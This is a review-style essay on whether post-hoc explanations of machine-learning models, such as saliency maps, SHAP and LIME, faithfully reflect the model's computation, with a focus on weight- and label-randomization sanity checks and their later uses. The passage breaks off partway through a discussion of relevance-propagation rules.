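# Whether explanations of a model's decisions are faithful to its parameters and computation

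## Plausible and faithful explanations

A post-hoc explanation gives reasons for an output that a machine-learning model has already produced. Lenders, hospitals and courts use models that were not designed to be readable, and the people affected often want to know why they got their result. The explanation may be a sentence ("declined because income is below 30,000"), a list of input features with scores, or an image with the important parts highlighted. It is faithful if it accurately describes what the model's output depended on. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, and much research concerns how to tell whether one is faithful.

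A trained model is a function. Engineers choose its architecture, which lays down the order of operations, and training sets its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers those operations use. Together they fix the output for every possible input. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write an ordinary neural network as

$$f(x) = W^m\phi(W^{m-1}\phi(\dots\phi(W^1x+b^1)\dots)+b^{m-1})+b^m$$

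Here $x$ is the input, $W^i$ and $b^i$ are the weights and offsets of layer $i$, and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. A layer's activation is the list of numbers it computes for one input. Anyone who has the weights can do this calculation exactly and still have little idea how the network does its task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this situation strange in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

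An explanation of a model has to be produced by a separate procedure. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the model as a function from inputs to class scores, and the explanation as another function that maps an input to an object of the same shape. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) goes further and treats any explanation as a simpler model that approximates the original. In both papers the model and the explanation are different functions, so evidence is needed to determine whether they agree.

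### Convincing people and describing the model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. Earlier papers had often conflated the two. They can differ, for example, when a system's builders add a text generator and train it on explanations that people wrote. The generator learns to produce the sort of reason a person would give, but nothing in its training ties that reason to the calculation behind the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasons.

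Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. People cannot tell whether an explanation matches the model, because if they already understood the model they would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Scoring explanations against reasons that human annotators have marked as correct has the same defect, since it rewards explanations for giving the reasons the model should have used, whether or not it used them. Measuring how well people perform with the explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the sensible-looking highlights and distrusting the others, even though none of the highlights reflect how the model reached its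 answer.

They hold explanations from supposedly readable models to the same standard. Some language networks use attention weights to combine information from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

Researchers still cannot replace human opinion with a direct measurement of faithfulness. In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) notes that nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies that rest on different assumptions. Sun compared three ways of highlighting the text that mattered to a prediction. Highlights that linked pairs of phrases did best on most properties, but they showed a trade-off between agreement with human annotators and one standard measure of faithfulness.

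Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation short enough to read is an approximation, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs, which a critic can find and use as counterexamples. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) similarly concede in *Grad-CAM* that one could argue the only fully faithful explanation of a network is its entire description, which no one can take in. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to establish how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. This seems right for choosing between methods. It is less helpful to someone who has received a refusal letter and wants that decision explained, unless faithfulness can also be graded for single decisions, which they list as a possibility and leave for others to work out.

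### How attribution methods assign scores

Many of the explanations that researchers have tested are attributions, which score each input feature by its importance to the output. For an image, the scores form a picture called a saliency map. Wang and colleagues point out that infinitely many attributions would add up correctly, because there are many scores to set and only one output to account for. Attribution methods differ in how they pick one.

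The simplest method uses the gradient, $\partial f_c/\partial x$, which measures how fast the score for class $c$ changes as each input value changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used it to draw saliency maps for image classifiers. For a linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is the pair of weights. A variant, gradient times input, multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching input value. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero.

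Both run into trouble where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit for an output that it alone determines. Their method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and accumulates gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

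$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the rest. The path has length 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1, the full change in the output. The scores always sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness.

Guided Backpropagation changes how the gradient is calculated. Software normally computes a gradient by working backwards from the output, layer by layer. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) do the same, but at each ReLU they set to zero every entry for which either the forward value or the gradient coming back is negative. The resulting pictures are much cleaner but, as the researchers acknowledge, are no longer true gradients of the model.

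GradCAM works further inside an image network, at the last convolutional layer, where the activations still form maps $A^k$ of where things are in the image. It averages the gradient of the class score $y^c$ over the $Z$ positions in each map, uses the averages as weights for the maps, and keeps the positive part of the sum:

$$\alpha^c_k=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha^c_kA^k\Big)$$

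The result is coarse, with 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. Multiplying it by a Guided Backpropagation image gives a sharper map called Guided GradCAM.

LIME needs no gradients, only the ability to run the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, switch parts of the input off at random, record the model's outputs, and fit a simple model $g$ to the results, with more weight on samples close to the original:

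$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathcal L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

$\mathcal L$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$, and $\Omega$ penalizes complexity. "Why Should I Trust You?" calls an explanation locally faithful if it corresponds to how the model behaves near the input.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Let $F$ be the set of features and $f_x(S)$ the model's expected output given only the features in $S$. The score of feature $i$ is a weighted average of the difference it makes when added to every possible set of the others:

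$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\big]$$

The scores plus the model's average output equal its output for this input. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive attribution has both this property and two others they consider desirable.

Different requirements single out different attribution methods, so proving that only one method meets a given set of requirements does not settle which scores are faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues compare two methods on the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of $(0,0)$ and an input of $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while Shapley averaging gives each variable half. Both methods' scores sum to the output, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

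Experiments also leave room for doubt. Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by covering patches of 2,510 images and correlating the drop in the network's score with each method's map. Guided GradCAM had the highest rank correlation, at 0.261, compared with 0.254 for GradCAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. Even the highest correlation is modest, and Adebayo and colleagues later found that Guided GradCAM's maps did not change when they replaced a network's weights with random numbers.

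### Four loan applicants

An explanation can fit every decision on file and still be wrong. For example, four people apply for a loan, and the lender declines the two with incomes of 20,000 and 25,000, who both live in postcode A. The same decisions could come from Model 1, which approves incomes of 30,000 or more, or Model 2, which approves anyone in postcode B.

| Income (thousands), postcode | Model 1: income rule | Model 2: postcode rule |
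|---|---|---|
| 20, A | declined | declined |
| 25, A | declined | declined |
| 40, B | approved | approved |
| 50, B | approved | approved |
| 40, A (new query) | approved | declined |

Suppose both refusals carry the explanation "Declined because income is below 30". This is faithful if the lender runs model 1 but false if it runs model 2, which does not use income. The explanation fits all four decisions and is plausible in either case, probably more plausible than the true explanation of model 2's refusals would be. Seeing more decisions would not show which model the lender runs, as long as everyone in postcode A earns under 30,000 and everyone in B earns more. The query (40, A) would show it, because model 1 approves that applicant and model 2 does not.

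Computing an attribution in place of the sentence does not remove the difficulty. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the average over the four applicants is 0.5, so SHAP has to divide a change of −0.5 between income and postcode for the applicant (20, A). Lundberg and Lee define the expected outputs as conditional averages. Among these four people, knowing either that the income is 20 or that the postcode is A brings the expected output to 0, so income and postcode each get −0.25 under both models. Lundberg and Lee also offer an approximation that treats the features as independent. It pairs incomes with postcodes from different people, and so runs the model on invented applicants, such as (40, A). Income then gets the whole −0.5 under model 1 and postcode gets the whole −0.5 under model 2, but the attributions distinguish the models only because of the invented applicants.

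Measures of faithfulness depend on similar choices. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately reflects the model's behaviour for a particular input. Its case study is the notice that US creditors must send with a refusal. The paper shows that a broad class of measures differ in which comparison inputs they use, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. One measure, sufficiency, keeps only the features that the explanation picks out and favours explanations for which the model's score falls little. Comprehensiveness deletes those features instead, and favours a large fall. Suppose a lender approves anyone with an adequate income or a guarantor, and an applicant has both. The explanation "approved because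 of income" does perfectly on sufficiency, because income alone secures the loan, but fails on comprehensiveness, because the guarantor would have secured it anyway. The paper shows that these two measures, and a third called infidelity, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. A bare statement that an explanation "scored well on faithfulness" is therefore hard to interpret.

### The same decisions by another route

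Model 3 stores a separate income threshold for each postcode, selects the one for the applicant's postcode, and compares the applicant's income with it. Both thresholds are 30, so model 3 gives the same output as model 1 on every input. The explanation "Declined because income is below 30, whatever the postcode" accurately describes the behaviour of both models. It also accurately describes model 1's computation, but it is misleading about model 3's, which uses the postcode to select the threshold.

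This makes no difference to the applicant refused today. It might matter to whoever approves the next update, because model 3, unlike model 1, stores a single number that could be changed to raise the threshold for postcode A alone.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the difference between faithfulness to a model's behaviour and faithfulness to its computation. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has what they call explanatory faithfulness if, for inputs from a stated distribution, the intermediate values it predicts at each layer are also close to the model's activations. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), post-hoc methods typically aim for behavioural faithfulness.

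Some explanation methods are designed to depend only on the function a network computes, regardless of its internal steps. Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs receive identical attributions, a condition they call implementation invariance. They reason that training can arrive at either of two sets of weights for the same function, and that it would be undesirable for the scores to depend on which. They construct two networks that compute the same function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ by different internal steps. At the input (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores back through the network by their own rules, give the two networks different attributions. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) lists Guided Backpropagation among the methods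 that lack implementation invariance.

Integrated Gradients cannot distinguish two networks that, like models 1 and 3, produce the same outputs through different computations. This is an advantage when explaining behaviour, but it means the method cannot provide evidence about computation. Scores that do vary with the implementation are not necessarily faithful either, because they may vary for reasons unrelated to how the network reaches its answer.

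Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They report this assumption without endorsing it, and model 3 also casts doubt on it. Under the assumption, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently must be unfaithful. A method would therefore fail if it correctly reported that model 3 uses the postcode step and model 1 doesn't.

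Examining a model's internals may not yield a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. Several different circuits (parts of the network) reproduced the behaviour, a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways, and several algorithms passed the causal tests for matching the network's internal states. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, argue that each network has a unique ideal explanation. Both could be right if there is one correct explanation and the usual tests are too weak to identify it. In that case, passing those tests is weaker evidence about the network's computation than it seems.

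Both kinds of faithfulness also concern only the model. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) illustrates this with two models that predict a natural phenomenon equally well, though only one shares the phenomenon's internal structure. Both models can be explained faithfully, so neither accurate predictions nor faithful explanations reveal which model has the right structure. Similarly, a faithful explanation of model 1 does not establish whether people who earn under 30,000 are less likely to repay.

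### What there is to check against

How thoroughly someone can check an explanation depends on what they can access. Someone with the weights can randomize them and see whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, the explanation cannot have depended on what the model learned. Someone who can choose the inputs can submit (40, A), which distinguishes model 1 from model 2 but not from model 3. To distinguish models 1 and 3, an investigator needs the internal values, and could find that changing the postcode changes which threshold model 3 retrieves, even though it never changes the decision. An auditor who sees only the lender's decisions and explanations can check whether they are consistent with each other, and for the four applicants they are consistent under all three models.

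## Randomizing the weights and the labels

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues designed two experiments to test whether explanations depend on what a network has learned. They randomized the network's weights in one and the labels in its training data in the other, then checked whether the explanations changed. The design comes from randomization tests in statistics, which compare a real experiment with a scrambled one.

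### How the two tests work

For the weight test, the experimenter computes saliency maps for a set of images, replaces some of the network's weights with random numbers, and recomputes the maps. In the cascading version, the experimenter starts at the layer nearest the output and randomizes one layer or block at a time towards the input, until no trained weights remain. In the independent version, the experimenter randomizes a single layer and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, which helps to show which layers the maps depend on.

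Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and randomized its weights in 17 blocks. They also used two much smaller networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST. They drew the random weights from a truncated normal distribution, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

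Re-initializing a network's weights changes both its outputs and its internal steps. The weight test therefore does not separate faithfulness to behaviour from faithfulness to computation, and a map that stays the same reflects neither change.

In the label test, the experimenter shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may carry the label 7, and trains the same architecture until it gives the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. The network can only do this by memorizing them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The experimenter then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels, using the same test images. Because both networks have trained weights, the test can catch an explanation that responds to the weights but not to the relationship between images and labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans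 with randomly assigned diagnoses. If shuffling the diagnoses doesn't change the explanations, they don't explain how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

A conference reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues was not fully convinced by the label test, because the features that help a network classify an image might also help it memorize the image. An accurate map could then look similar even after the labels were shuffled. The reviewer still agreed that one would hope to see a difference. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, researchers had reported the label test only for attributions, although it would work for any type of explanation with a suitable measure of similarity.

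### Measuring how alike two maps are

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps with four measures, two of which are versions of the Spearman rank correlation. This ranks the pixels of each map by score and then compares the ranks. For $n$ pixels without ties it is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s ranks in the two maps. Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. Adebayo and colleagues calculated it once on the raw scores, where a negative score means that a pixel counts against the class, and once on absolute values, which keep only the strength of each score.

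The signed and absolute versions can give very different correlations. For example, a map of four pixels might have scores (1, −2, 3, −4) before randomization and (−1, −2, 3, 4) after. In absolute value both maps are (1, 2, 3, 4), so the correlation is 1. With the signs kept, the ranks are (3, 2, 4, 1) and (2, 1, 3, 4), and the correlation is −0.2. Pictures of the absolute values would be identical, even though the last pixel has gone from the strongest evidence against the class to the strongest evidence for it.

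The other two measures come from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two maps within small windows. The histogram of gradients (HOG) measure divides each map into cells, here 16 by 16 pixels, records the direction and strength of the edges in each cell, and correlates the results for the two maps. Both suit natural photographs, so Adebayo and colleagues used them only on ImageNet.

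To find out what a low score looks like, they compared gradient maps for 50 ImageNet images with random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero, so a high score means that two maps have something in common. However, that could be just the outline of the photograph that both maps started from. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains a graph-based model of the Earth system, controls for this by comparing the trained model's explanation with the randomized model's, and each of them with the input.

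### Which methods responded in 2018

Plain gradients and GradCAM's coarse maps changed when the weights were randomized. In the label test, plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, changed substantially. GradCAM's maps became more disconnected. In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) counts only two of the methods as having fully passed.

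With Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the result depended on the similarity measure. The signed rank correlation for Inception v3 dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG all stayed high, and in the example photograph of a junco, the bird was still recognizable after several blocks of randomization. The label test on MNIST had a similar result. Many attributions changed sign, but the digit was still clearly visible, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could take such a map for a legitimate explanation.

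They traced this to the multiplication by the input. Gradient times input scores a pixel with value $x_i$ and gradient $g_i$ as $x_ig_i$, and Integrated Gradients often behaves similarly. They kept an image fixed and multiplied it by random vectors in place of gradients. The score is zero wherever $x_i=0$ and tends to be large in magnitude wherever $x_i$ is large, with a sign that depends on the random number. MNIST digits sit on a background of zeros, so the digit's shape stays visible whatever the gradient. One reviewer thought that the effect mainly held for MNIST, and that the underlying fault was treating zero as special, since black has no special meaning in a natural photograph.

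If randomizing the weights scrambles the signs in a saliency map but leaves its outline intact, it is hard to say whether the method has passed. The map's values do depend on the weights, but people normally look at the map, often with the signs removed, and see little change. Chaszczewicz notes that a good score on a proper metric is not enough if people use a method by looking at its pictures.

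Guided Backpropagation did worst, along with Guided GradCAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation's maps by GradCAM's. The paper reports that neither method's maps changed, no matter how much of the network was randomized. Adebayo and colleagues later corrected an earlier statement that Guided Backpropagation was completely invariant. In a note published with their code, they explain that randomizing the higher layers does not change its maps, but randomizing the lower layers distorts them. Even so, the map from a completely random network looks very much like the input image.

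Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones and drew a Guided Backpropagation map for one X-ray. They then replaced all the network's weights with random values and drew the map again. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable, so a radiologist convinced by the first would have had the same reason to be convinced by the second. In the label test on MNIST, the maps did change when the network was trained on random labels, but most of the digit still had positive scores.

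The result for Guided GradCAM is less certain. GradCAM's maps changed, and Guided GradCAM multiplies them by the Guided Backpropagation maps, so its score should be zero wherever GradCAM's is. A reviewer noticed that the Guided GradCAM pictures in the submitted paper looked identical, pixel for pixel, to the Guided Backpropagation pictures beside them, even in a corner where GradCAM's score was zero, and took this to be a mistake. The published paper still concluded that Guided GradCAM fails.

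### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks the places in an image where brightness changes sharply, without any training or model. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with saliency maps for Inception v3 and found a striking resemblance. The closest matches were Guided Backpropagation and its variants, which had also responded least to randomization. Edges tend to fall where people expect the evidence to be, such as around the outline of a bird, so a viewer can easily read them as the reason for the classification. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

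They also showed how edges can appear in a map without any learning. Their example is a network with one convolutional layer, which slides a 3-by-3 filter $w$ over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big)$$

In a one-layer convolutional network, the gradient at a pixel is a sum of filter weights, and only the pattern of active ReLUs among the nine around the pixel determines which weights are included. Every pixel in a uniform patch has the same pattern and therefore the same gradient. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge stands out in the gradient map even if the filter is random. The paper suggests only that something similar might hold for networks with many layers. A reviewer answered that a one-layer convolutional network is a combination of edge detection and pooling, so a map full of edges might be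 an accurate explanation of it.

An explanation method can depend on the model's weights even when its maps look like the output of an edge detector. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) introduces SEAMS, a method whose maps can look this way. For 100 ImageNet images, the maps from a trained network and from a fully randomized one had an average Pearson correlation of 0.278. After thresholding, the regions they selected overlapped on only about 4% of the area that either map covered. The trained weights therefore largely determine which regions SEAMS selects.

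From their results Adebayo and colleagues drew a conclusion about tasks. Every explanation method has invariances, meaning changes to the model or the data that leave its output the same. Write $E(x,f)$ for the explanation of model $f$ at input $x$, and $T(f)$ for the model after some change. If

$$E(x,f)=E(x,T(f))$$

then $E$ is no use for any task that depends on telling $f$ from $T(f)$. A developer who is looking for a fault in the weights needs explanations that differ when the weights differ. Where the architecture alone is of interest, the same method might still be informative, because even an untrained convolutional network processes images in a structured way.

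This argument can rule out a method for a task, but it gives no comparable reason to accept one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy with a checklist for reporting attributions, treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) dispute some of the 2018 failures, arguing that the choice of images and tasks confounded the results.

### Later uses of the tests

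The 2018 results cover a few methods on older networks, but the weight test has become a common check on new explanation methods. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) reports that one such method clearly passed. The method explains vision transformers, which are image networks built around attention, by the parts of the object they recognize. Re-initializing the network's class prototypes (its learned representations of each class) cut accuracy from about 92% to 1.5% on two datasets, and the rank correlation between the old and new explanations was zero.

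Some methods still fail. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) re-initialized the last three feed-forward layers of VGG16, an image classifier, and compared maps from several methods before and after. The maps from SplitLRP, one of the paper's own methods, barely changed even though the layers leading to the class scores had become random. Their HOG similarity was about 0.99 and their Spearman correlation about 1.00.

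Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, found that the outcome of randomizing the weights could depend more on the network than on the explanation method. They tested Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a SmoothGrad version of each on three object detectors, which are networks that find the objects in a photograph and draw boxes around them. Using 15 images, they scored by eye how much the maps changed when the weights were random. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD512. On Faster R-CNN, the two Integrated Gradients methods scored 5 and the two Guided Backpropagation methods scored 1.

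Guided Backpropagation did well on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLUs, so the method behaves there like the plain gradient. Results for Integrated Gradients did not carry over between networks either. *GNN-VIEW* reports that it does fairly well under randomization on the Earth-system model, despite its poor reputation from earlier work. It would be unsafe to tell an auditor that a method "passes the randomization test" without naming the network, and it would be better to repeat the test on the model being audited.

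Similarity measures were again a problem in these later studies. After randomization, the maps for Faster R-CNN showed a checkerboard pattern. SSIM stayed high even when the pattern shifted across the image, because the shifted checkerboards looked alike. Padmanabhan and colleagues write in one place that every method passes the weight test and in another that Faster R-CNN fails it. Such inconsistencies are more likely because there is no agreed threshold for passing.

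They ran the label test on a detector trained to find rubbish in sonar images of the sea. They shuffled the class labels, added noise to the positions of the boxes, and trained the detector until it reached 80% average precision on the scrambled training data. All four methods passed the test, though for some objects the maps differed only in texture and intensity. They suggest testing each class of object separately.

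Randomization can also make an attribution map too flat to compare with the original. *GeoXplain* (2026) randomized the weather-forecasting model Aurora and found that the attributions from four methods became almost flat, with less than a thousandth of their former energy on average. Rank correlation is undefined for a perfectly flat map, because its values can't be ranked. *Playing the network backward* (2026) met this problem with LIME and a version of SHAP on a random image network, and set the similarity to 0 by convention. The flat maps were correct, because the random network's output no longer depended on which parts of the image were visible. A reported similarity of 0 can therefore come from either an explanation that correctly shows no dependence or one that highlights unrelated pixels.

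Meijer and Bos (2025), in *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer*, applied the weight test to a different kind of output, the embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents an image or a caption. Similar items should have embeddings that lie close together. Their method hides random parts of an image and measures how far the embedding of the masked image lies from that of a reference item. It then combines the masks that gave the largest and smallest distances into a map. They ran the test on a picture of a bee compared with a picture of a fly, shuffling the weights in the 16 layers of VGG16.

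Shuffling from the top down brought the Spearman correlation to 0.09 after one layer. It rose to 0.28 after two and then stayed between −0.27 and 0.02. Shuffling from the bottom up also brought it close to zero by the end. But when Meijer and Bos shuffled one layer at a time, the correlation was above 0.4 for ten of the sixteen layers and reached 0.92 for one of them. They conclude that the maps depend strongly on the model, and the cascading results support this for the one pair of images tested. The 0.92 could mean that the maps are insensitive to that layer, or that shuffling it hardly changed the embedding, so no change in the map would be expected. Measuring the change in the embedding alongside the change in the map would distinguish the two.

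### Written explanations of a solubility predictor

*DISSOLVR* (Ramani, Arora and colleagues, 2026) applied the weight test to written explanations. DISSOLVR predicts how much of a compound will dissolve in a given solvent by adding the outputs of many decision trees. A chemist could in principle follow the trees, but the raw numbers mean little, so a language model turns them into a written explanation.

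The language model works in six stages. It first describes the molecules from their structural formulas alone. It then receives the numerical properties that DISSOLVR uses and their SHAP scores. In the third stage it receives the predicted solubility, the paths through the trees and a table of interactions between compound and solvent. Ramani and colleagues withhold the prediction until this stage so that the language model does not simply work backwards from the answer. In the remaining stages it writes an explanation, checks it against the evidence and shortens it. For the drug bezafibrate in an alcohol at 323 K, for example, the evidence included a SHAP score of +0.15 for temperature and −0.18 for the complexity of the molecule. The final text described a moderate solubility, limited mainly by the drug itself.

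Ramani and colleagues asked 22 chemists to rate such explanations, and the chemists gave them an average of 3.75 out of 5 for quality. They also agreed slightly more with the predictions after reading the explanations, by 0.17 on a five-point scale. But they had little ability to judge the predictions independently, since they had placed compounds in the right solubility band only 17.9% of the time when unaided, and guessing would give 20%. Their ratings measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

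A language model already knows a good deal of chemistry, so it could write a plausible explanation of why bezafibrate dissolves in alcohol without using any of DISSOLVR's numbers. To test for this, Ramani and colleagues generated explanations for 30 samples from the trained predictor and from a randomly initialized copy, using identical prompt templates. A language model then scored how far the two texts agreed on a scale from 1 to 5. The average scores were 1.37 for the conclusion, 1.53 for the reasoning, 1.90 for the causes given and 2.53 for the overlap in what the texts covered, with an overall mean of 1.83.

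These low scores make it unlikely that the language model was reciting general chemistry and ignoring the evidence it received. The experiment supports the claim that the text depends on that evidence, which is weaker than the claim by Ramani and colleagues that the text is "strictly faithful" to it. A language model that misread the sign of every SHAP score, reporting positive contributions as negative, would also produce very different texts for the trained and random predictors.

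It is also unclear whether the texts differed because of the SHAP scores or the predicted solubility, since randomizing the predictor changes both and the language model is given both. If the language model ignored the SHAP scores and made up reasons for the predicted solubility, one text would explain why a compound dissolves well and the other why it dissolves badly, and the judge would find little agreement. Keeping the prediction fixed and replacing only the SHAP scores would separate these possibilities. Comparing two texts from the same trained predictor would also help, because language models can word and organize an answer differently each time, and some of the disagreement may come from that.

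An explanation that reports every SHAP score correctly is at most as faithful as the scores themselves. SHAP scores for the same model depend on how the calculation treats related features, as with the four loan applicants. Comparing a trained predictor with a random one does not test whether the way SHAP divides credit among the features matches how DISSOLVR reached its prediction.

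## What a passed or failed randomization test shows

Neither a pass nor a fail on the weight randomization test is easy to interpret. A saliency map can stay much the same after the weights are randomized because it does not depend on what the network learned. This can also happen because the randomized network still works much like the trained one, in which case an accurate method would fail the test too. And a map can change completely without being faithful to either network. Work since 2018 has found examples of all three cases.

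### Why Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) explains why Guided Backpropagation produces a recognizable picture even from a random network. The paper begins with a small image network with one convolutional layer and one fully connected layer. All its weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

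The convolutional layer compares each small patch $y$ of the image with $N$ filters $w_i$. Let $V_i$ be the weight that links filter $i$, at that position, to the class score. The gradient of the class score with respect to the patch is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}V_i\,\mathbb 1[w_i\cdot y>0]\,w_i$$

The term $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the filter responds to the patch and 0 if the ReLU blocks it. A random filter that responds must point at least partly in the direction of the patch. Over many such filters the sideways components cancel, and the average is a multiple of the patch itself:

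$$\mathbb E\big[\mathbb 1[w\cdot y>0]\,w\big]=\frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

In the plain gradient, $V_i$ is negative as often as it is positive, so these multiples also cancel and the map is noise. Guided Backpropagation sets every negative $V_i$ to zero. The remaining multiples add up in the direction of the patch, so the method roughly copies the patch into the map. Repeating this for every patch reproduces the image, whichever class score the calculation started from.

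The copying works only if there are enough filters for the size of the patch. Nie and colleagues estimate that, for patches of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, at most about a thousand filters are needed to keep the error below 0.1. In their experiments, 256 filters were enough for a random convolutional network to reproduce a photograph of a tabby cat. A fully connected network, where every unit takes in the whole image, produced noise. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a smaller photograph, it produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

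Training changes which parts of the image appear in a Guided Backpropagation map, because trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, and patches without those patterns drop out. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights in VGG16's convolutional layers and randomized the fully connected layers above them, the map looked almost the same. When they randomized only the first convolutional layer, the map became blurred. This agrees with Adebayo and colleagues' published correction.

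Nie and colleagues also made a tiny change to a photograph of a panda so that VGG16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed. So Guided Backpropagation depends on some of the weights but barely on the class. Its map can show which patterns the convolutional layers pick up, but not why the network chose "busby" over "panda".

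### How scores lose track of the class

Guided Backpropagation belongs to a group of methods that pass scores backwards through the network using modified rules instead of the true gradient. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested a range of these methods and found that all but one produced maps that did not depend on the later layers' weights. They also confirmed that a bug in the code behind the 2018 results had kept the maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM identical even after randomization reached the early layers. This supports the reviewer who suspected a mistake in the Guided GradCAM pictures.

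Several of the methods use what Sixt and colleagues call the $z^+$ rule, including a common version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Each neuron in a layer has a score, and the rule divides it among the neurons below in proportion to their positive contributions. For one layer this amounts to multiplying the list of scores by a matrix $Z^+$ with no negative entries. For the whole network the map is

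$$r=Z_1^+Z_2^+\cdots Z_k^+\,v$$

where $v$ holds the starting scores and so carries the choice of class.

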